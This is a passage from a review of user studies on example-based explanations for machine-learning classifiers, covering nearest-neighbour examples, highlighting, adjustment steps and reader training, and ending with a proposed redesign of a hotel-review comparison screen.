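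The neighbours improved people's predictions. In the final block of 20 photographs, people who saw them correctly predicted the classifier's answer 14.3 times on average, compared with 12.8 for people who didn't. But the classifier labelled 14 photographs correctly in every block, so anyone who could recognise baseball could have scored 14 by always predicting that the classifier would be right. After two blocks with neighbours and feedback, people scored only 0.3 higher than that.

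Meanwhile, the group shown neighbours got worse at recognising baseball, a task most people can do at a glance. Its accuracy fell from 98.9 percent to 92.4 percent in the first block with neighbours and was 93.4 percent in the next, so mistakes rose from about one in 90 photographs to one in 14. The group without neighbours stayed at about 98 percent throughout.

Glasgow and colleagues think that the neighbours influenced how people saw the photograph. The researchers had picked photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so a picture of a soccer match might appear above a row of baseball fields. People may also have mixed up the two questions and given the classifier's likely answer as their own. Either way, the examples worsened a judgement that people had been making almost perfectly. Too much material probably wasn't the cause, since four photographs take little time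 to look at. People who saw the neighbours were also slightly less confident in their predictions, although these were more accurate.

Other picture studies are more favourable. *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* tested 320 lay people and 11 experts on ordinary photographs and dog breeds, including images altered slightly to fool a classifier. People were more accurate with nearest neighbours than with heatmaps, but that comparison does not show how much neighbours help someone who has neither.

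*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 people playing a game in which software guesses what they are drawing. When the software failed, people who saw other players' drawings of the intended object felt that they understood the software better and thought it more capable. People who instead saw similar drawings of different objects did not always think better of it, possibly because the drawings sometimes exposed its limitations. Because the study measured opinions, an example that reveals a weakness can look like a bad explanation, even though examples helped most by revealing weaknesses in the study by Chen and colleagues.

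### Documents that people chose to read

More recent work on text suggests that people will read quite a lot under the right conditions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and two of the three groups also got a written explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on before deciding whether to use the verdict or do more research.

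Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people clicked 10 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues think the rate was higher in their study partly because the documents opened inside the task, beside the claim. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8 percent of their decisions, more often than any other source of information. They followed the model's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent of the time when it was wrong.

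These results count against a strong version of the burden account, in which people usually skip extra text. But the participants had time to read and were paid for it, with up to five minutes per claim and about £9 an hour. They also saved effort when they had a written explanation. In the groups that had one, 55 and 57 percent opened all of the documents, compared with 83 percent in the group without one.

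But the documents were not examples. Someone checking a claim about windmills can often settle it by finding the relevant sentence in a document about windmills, whereas a review of another hotel offers no such sentence. The experiment also doesn't show how much reading the documents improved people's decisions, because all three groups had access to them and people may have opened documents without reading them.

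According to Warren and colleagues' summary of earlier fact-checking research, explanations that used actual examples or highlighting seemed to have little effect on how well people judged claims, but could lead people to rely on a model even when it was demonstrably wrong.

### What varied between the studies

The next table sets these experiments beside three that appeared earlier. It leaves out those that had no comparison group or measured only opinions.

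| Study | Material | Choice of examples | Could people see the model fail on an example? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tables and biographies | Two nearest | Yes | 10 to 11 points more accurate than alone |
| Lai and Tan | Hotel reviews | Nearest of each class | No | 3 points more accurate than alone, not significant |
| Cau and Spano | Tables | Three nearest | No | None measurable |
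| Wang and Yin | Tables | One of each predicted class, model right on both | No | No better than feature-based explanations |
| Liu and colleagues | Butterflies and moths | Nearest of each class | No | 17 points worse than random examples, or 18 better if matched to human judgement |
| Yang and colleagues | Photographs | By simulated learner | No | Helpful sets better than random ones, only when the model was right |
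| Glasgow and colleagues | Photographs | Four nearest | No | Better at predicting the model, worse at the task itself |

The kind of material does not explain when examples helped and when they failed. Examples failed with some tables and some pictures, and the one clear gain in accuracy over working alone was as large for biographies as for tables, although the burden account predicts a smaller gain for text. With 13 people per task, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and anyone who relied on the double warning could skip the neighbours' texts. Still, people learned more new cues from the biographies than from the tables, the opposite of what we would expect if text were only a burden.

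None of these experiments varied the length of the texts, so the prediction that texts get rapidly harder to compare as they grow longer is still untested. Comparing results for hotel reviews in one study with results for biographies in another wouldn't test it either, because the tasks, readers and payments also differed.

Changing which examples were shown, but not how many, made a large difference for the butterflies and a smaller one for the photographs. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions (2025)* also reports that people unfamiliar with a subject spotted more of a model's errors when they were shown neighbours that were typical of their class instead of merely close. Cognitive load could still play a part if badly matched examples are harder to compare, but none of these studies measured that.

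The effect of examples seems to depend on what readers already know. Examples can make an unfamiliar category clearer to people who know little about it, and so help them accept a correct answer, as with the photographs. To recognise a wrong answer, readers need to know which differences matter, and the neighbours of the Kannada digits did not provide that knowledge. The double warning is an exception because even a novice can learn from it that the model is unreliable on similar cases. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the five people who did worst alone got 43.8 percent right without examples and 52.5 percent with them. But five people is a very small sample, and people picked for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway.

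The pattern of results best matches whether people could see the model's own errors on the examples. Of the studies in the table, only Chen and colleagues showed both the true label and the model's prediction for each neighbour, and only they found a clear gain over people's own accuracy. This partly fits the burden account, since examples worked best when people could learn something from them without comparing cases. It also suggests that the benefit came less from the examples themselves than from the accompanying information about the model's reliability.

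To check this, an experimenter could give two groups the same biographies and neighbours, but show the model's predictions for the neighbours to only one group. A third group could see the neighbours' labels and predictions but not their texts. If the third group did as well as the group that saw both the texts and the predictions, the texts would have been unnecessary. If it did worse, reading them must have helped.

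## What makes shown examples easier to use?

Researchers have tried to make each step of using an example-based explanation easier, from reading the examples to working out what they imply, but each remedy can introduce new errors.

### Showing fewer examples

Showing fewer reviews saves reading time, but if a model bases its prediction on several training cases, leaving some out makes the explanation incomplete. Su and colleagues describe three ways to handle this trade-off.

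| Design | Cases the model uses | Cases on the screen | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | All relevant ones | All of them | Too much to read |
| Show a selection | All relevant ones | A few | The explanation is incomplete |
| Use less | A few | The same few | The model may be less accurate |

Showing only some of the examples a model used can mislead. Suppose a model takes a vote among five neighbours, three labelled "harmful" and two "benign". If the labels are unrelated to how close the neighbours are, the nearest neighbour's label will differ from the result of the vote 40 percent of the time, and the majority label among the nearest three will differ 30 percent of the time. A model that uses few enough neighbours to show them all avoids this problem. Su and colleagues saw only small differences in accuracy across the narrow range of neighbour counts they tried, so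 using fewer may reduce accuracy only slightly.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries from one to four similar cases. People gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true value, and the midpoint counted as their estimate. Errors fell when people had two examples instead of one, but rose between three and four (p = 0.0014). In a simulation, estimates calculated from the examples kept improving as the number of examples grew towards eight. A fourth example therefore adds useful information that people seem unable to use, even in a table with six attributes. This is some of the best evidence that extra examples can be a burden, although the study did not measure cognitive load.

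A designer who shows only a few examples also has to choose them well. Schoenegger and Roth propose a selection relevance score for examples from a language model's training data. The score uses gradients, which are lists of the small parameter changes that training on a text would call for. It measures how closely a weighted mix of the examples' gradients can reproduce the gradient of the new case:

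score = squared length of the new case's gradient ÷ squared error of the mix.

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the new case's gradient is (3, 3). With two nearly identical examples, (5, 1) and (5, 0), the closest mix is (5, 1), so the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8 and the score is 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25. If (1, 3) replaces (5, 0), the closest mix puts 60 percent of the weight on the new example and gives (2.6, 2.2). The squared error falls to 0.8 and the score rises to 22.5. A varied pair can therefore score much higher than two similar examples.

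Schoenegger and Roth tested three small language models on 1,000 new cases, with ten examples for each. They report scores in decibels, where 0 means that the examples do no better than a list of zeros. The examples with the largest estimated influence scored between −23 and −22, while random examples scored −2.6. They then tried to balance influence against coverage by choosing examples that represented the other influential texts without repeating each other. This raised the scores by only a few decibels, still well below random. Examples that shared many words with the new case scored 22, and about 30 when the coverage method was also used.

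The *least* influential examples scored −0.1, better than random ones, but that doesn't make them good explanations. The weights must add up to 1, so a mix of large gradients usually stays large, while a mix of tiny ones is close to zero and scores about 0 whatever the texts contain. The strong result for shared words is more encouraging, because readers can see that kind of similarity. But Schoenegger and Roth did not test any of the selections on people, and they say it would take user studies to show whether the selections help.

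### Showing typical examples

Ford and Keane, whose participants struggled to spot errors with Kannada digits, later tested a different way to choose the examples in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. For each digit, a program builds a prototype by taking the median of every pixel across the training images. It also finds the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier, then shows the three training images of the predicted digit that are most like the prototype in those parts. If the classifier has made a mistake, the new image should look out of place beside three typical examples of the wrong digit.

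In the experiment, 98 people judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong. One group saw typical examples and the other saw ordinary nearest neighbours.

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong classifications (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of accurate judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Time per item | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

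People became more suspicious of errors without losing confidence in correct answers, and they worked about 18 percent faster. Their trust in the system and their helpfulness ratings for the examples did not change reliably. The typical examples were further from the new image than its nearest neighbours, so the examples closest to a new case are not always the easiest to use.

The ranking formula compares each training image with the prototype and leaves out the new image. If the program ranks every training image of the predicted digit, as the paper describes, it will pick the same three images each time the classifier predicts that digit. This could be an advantage for texts, because people would need to read the examples only once and could then rely on memory. However, an unusual but correctly classified case might also look out of place. Texts have no pixels to take a median of, so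 a designer would need another way to find a typical fake review.

### Marking what corresponds

The strongest evidence on how to help people compare texts comes from Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*. They gave 271 people a short summary and three news articles, and asked which article the summary came from. A language model's similarity score appeared beside each article. In 12 of the 16 questions, the articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. Choosing the article with the highest score gave the right answer to a third of these hard questions, no better than guessing.

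One group saw nothing more. Another saw SHAP, a common feature-based explanation, which coloured the words that had raised or lowered the similarity score. A third saw three key sentences that a summarising program had picked from each article. The remaining two groups saw highlighting that Kim and colleagues had designed for this task. For each sentence of the summary, a program found the three most similar sentences in every article and marked them in a matching colour, with exact matches in the darkest shade. One version measured similarity by shared words and the other by meaning.

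| Help on hard questions | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores only | 46.6% | 41.7 seconds |
| SHAP | 35.2% | Shorter |
| Key sentences | 36.7% | 48.9 seconds |
| Sentences matched by meaning | 58.6% | 32.9 seconds |

Matching sentences by shared words also raised accuracy significantly. Every group saw the same articles, so these differences came from what the highlighting drew attention to. Highlighting the key sentences made people slower and less accurate, so highlighting fewer sentences was not enough. In one question, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels. Neither SHAP nor the summarising program clearly marked that passage, but both kinds of matching did. People comparing articles need to know how they differ, but a general summary keeps what is important in each one.

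Most people in every group said the highlights were helpful, including the two groups that did worse with them.

Matching suited this task especially well because the right article was, by definition, the one that contained the details in the summary. But two hotel reviews can share many details and have different labels. Highlighting every match between the Omni complaint and the deceptive example would draw attention to the wives and the poor service, which might make an irrelevant resemblance more convincing.

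Other interfaces line up corresponding passages from many texts. *AbstractExplorer* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for researchers who want an overview of the 1,057 paper abstracts from a single conference. A language model sorts the sentences by purpose, such as describing a method or a finding, then divides each sentence into phrases and gives each phrase one of nine colour-coded roles. The interface groups sentences with the same sequence of roles and can align them so that corresponding phrases start at the same point on each line. Someone who wants to know how many people usually take part in a study can then read down a column instead of searching every abstract.

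The design draws on the theory of structural alignment, and Gu and colleagues tested it with 24 people while tracking their eye movements. They concluded that ordering, colouring and aligning the sentences work best together. According to extracts from the paper on Hypothes.is, a web annotation site, eleven participants preferred the version with all three features and six preferred plain text. Eleven people reported their lowest load with the full version, and another eleven with plain text. The features therefore seem to suit some readers much better than others, and the counts don't show that they reduce load overall.

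A reader of aligned texts also depends on the labels. If the language model gives a phrase the wrong role, the phrase ends up in the wrong column, where the reader may never look for it. In earlier interviews about possible designs, one researcher told Gu and colleagues, "I don't know if I would agree with whoever's classification of what's important".

Scientific abstracts are unusually easy to align because most follow a similar plan. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), legal professionals thought the tool could help them compare contracts, but some doubted it would work for memos and other texts with less regular styles. *Open Response Explorer* (2026) distinguishes interfaces that use a structure defined in advance from those that help people discover one. Hotel reviews follow no fixed plan, but a designer could still define categories in advance, such as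 the room and the reason for the trip.

### Showing how a difference changes the answer

A reader may find every difference between an example and the new case and still not know what the differences imply. Property valuers deal with this by adjusting the price of a similar house for each difference, and Zhang and colleagues based their explanations on the same idea. Their program changes the example's attributes one at a time until they match the new case, using the model to estimate how each change affects the price.

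In one published case, the first example is a house that sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800. Improving its condition by one grade adds $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to downtown adds $44,800, which brings the price to about $570,700. The same procedure lowers a second house's price from $710,000 to $662,300. Weighting the two results by similarity, at 46 and 54 percent, gives an estimate of about $620,200, compared with $659,400 without the adjustments.

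The steps also give readers something to question. The $44,800 is for moving the house only a twentieth of a mile, which seems far too much. A reader who saw only the two houses and their prices would not notice this problem.

In the experiment with 330 people, those who saw the step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors than people shown only the examples, a straight-line trend fitted to the examples, or single-step adjustments from a simpler formula. They also gave narrower ranges. Single-step adjustments were no better than unadjusted examples, so the gain depended on how well the adjustments followed the model.

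The steps take up a lot of space, and some of the 25 students in an earlier study called them "overwhelming". Most kept the columns of intermediate steps closed. One was convinced by the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and later felt too lazy to open the columns. People can therefore benefit from the adjusted prices without checking how the program reached them, but they will then miss any implausible steps. One of the five property professionals Zhang and colleagues interviewed was concerned that the houses in the intermediate steps don't exist and so have no market price.

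Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on tables. For a text classifier that adds up word weights, as Lai and Tan's does, a program could explain the difference between two reviews exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a positive score means "deceptive" and a fake review scores 1.5. The new review is the same except that it lacks "husband" (−0.8) and "vacation" (−0.6) and includes "bathroom" (−0.7). Its score is −0.6, so the classifier labels it genuine despite the resemblance. Neural networks don't have a fixed weight for each word, so a program would have to rewrite the example step by step, and some of the half-rewritten reviews might make little sense.

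### Teaching readers what to look for

Lai and colleagues tried to teach people which features help identify a fake hotel review before asking them to judge any. Some workers read guidelines drawn from earlier research. According to these, fake reviews are vague about the hotel's layout, focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and use more superlatives. Other workers practised on ten reviews. They guessed whether each was fake, then saw the answer, with words that suggested a fake in red and words that suggested a genuine review in green.

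The first experiment had 480 workers in six groups, including one that got no training. Each worker then judged 20 new reviews without help. The trained groups scored about 60 percent, but only those who had read the guidelines or practised on randomly chosen reviews did reliably better than the untrained group. Two methods of choosing practice reviews to cover the most important words did no better than random choice.

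Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering students to think aloud during the same task. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered and used a few of them. Of the 12 who had seen practice reviews, seven just memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words mattered. Memorised words are a poor guide when the setting changes. Lai and colleagues point out that someone reviewing a New York hotel might mention Chicago to make a specific comparison.

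In a second experiment, workers trained with both guidelines and examples also got help while they judged the reviews. Red and green highlighting raised accuracy to about 70 percent, while highlighting in a single colour made no reliable difference. The two colours may have worked partly by revealing the model's answer, since a reader can see which one dominates. Also showing the model's prediction brought no further significant gain, which fits this explanation. Of the 320 workers who saw the two-colour highlighting, 26 were more accurate than the model on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment.

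Training can also give people too much confidence in the model. Lai and colleagues happened to select only practice reviews that the model had classified correctly, so workers never saw it fail during training. Workers' opinions of the training were also unreliable. In the first experiment, 90 percent of workers given both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, but that group did not score significantly better than the untrained group (p = 0.10).

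### Letting a language model write the comparison

A language model could write a short comparison of all three reviews, noting for instance that two guests mention a wife but only the third describes the room. The reader would then not have to read the reviews or search them for matches. Kim and colleagues decided against newly written summaries in their experiment because such summaries are more likely to include information that is not in the original text.

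Readers could catch such mistakes only by going back to the reviews, and a fluent comparison gives them less reason to do so. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who had a written explanation were much less likely to open every source document. The students who kept the price adjustments closed behaved similarly. Readers who stop checking save time but depend on the comparison being right.

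An experimenter could measure this by planting errors in some of the comparisons, such as attributing a detail from an example to the new case, and recording how often readers notice. Placing the original sentence beside each claim should help, because readers could check the claim against one sentence instead of a whole review.

### Redesigning the two-review screen

Lai and Tan placed the complaint about the Omni above two complete example reviews. A new version of the screen could keep the whole complaint and replace the examples with a table of corresponding details. A full table would have a row for each guideline, but two rows are enough to show the idea.

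| What to compare | New case: the Omni | Deceptive example: Ambassador East | Genuine example: Hard Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the trip | Customer training at a hospital, with his wife | An air show, with his wife | A family stay |
| The room | Smell of mildew | Worn furnishings | Number of windows, bathrobe in the closet, bedside lamps |

The guidelines would stay on the screen, because students who had to memorise them found there were too many. The reader would learn from them that fake reviews often dwell on things outside the hotel, which makes the mentions of hospital training and the wife mildly suspicious. The reader would probably still lean towards "deceptive" despite the mention of mildew, but for better reasons than the review's negative tone.

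The table has no row for tone, and a genuine complaint would be a better example than the cheerful Hard Rock review. The designer could reuse the same few typical reviews on many screens so that readers become familiar with them. If the screen also showed the model's prediction for the new case, it could show whether the model had classified each example correctly, preferably using reviews that were not in the model's training data.

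The original screen had more than 620 words, which take over two and a half minutes to read. The complaint and this small table have fewer than 200 words and take about 50 seconds. The complete examples would remain one click away, and each detail in the table would link to the sentence it came from.

The table could still mislead readers if the program that fills it in misses a detail, and readers might ignore anything in the complaint that the table has no row for. Even a perfect table would be limited by how useful the guidelines are for detecting deception.
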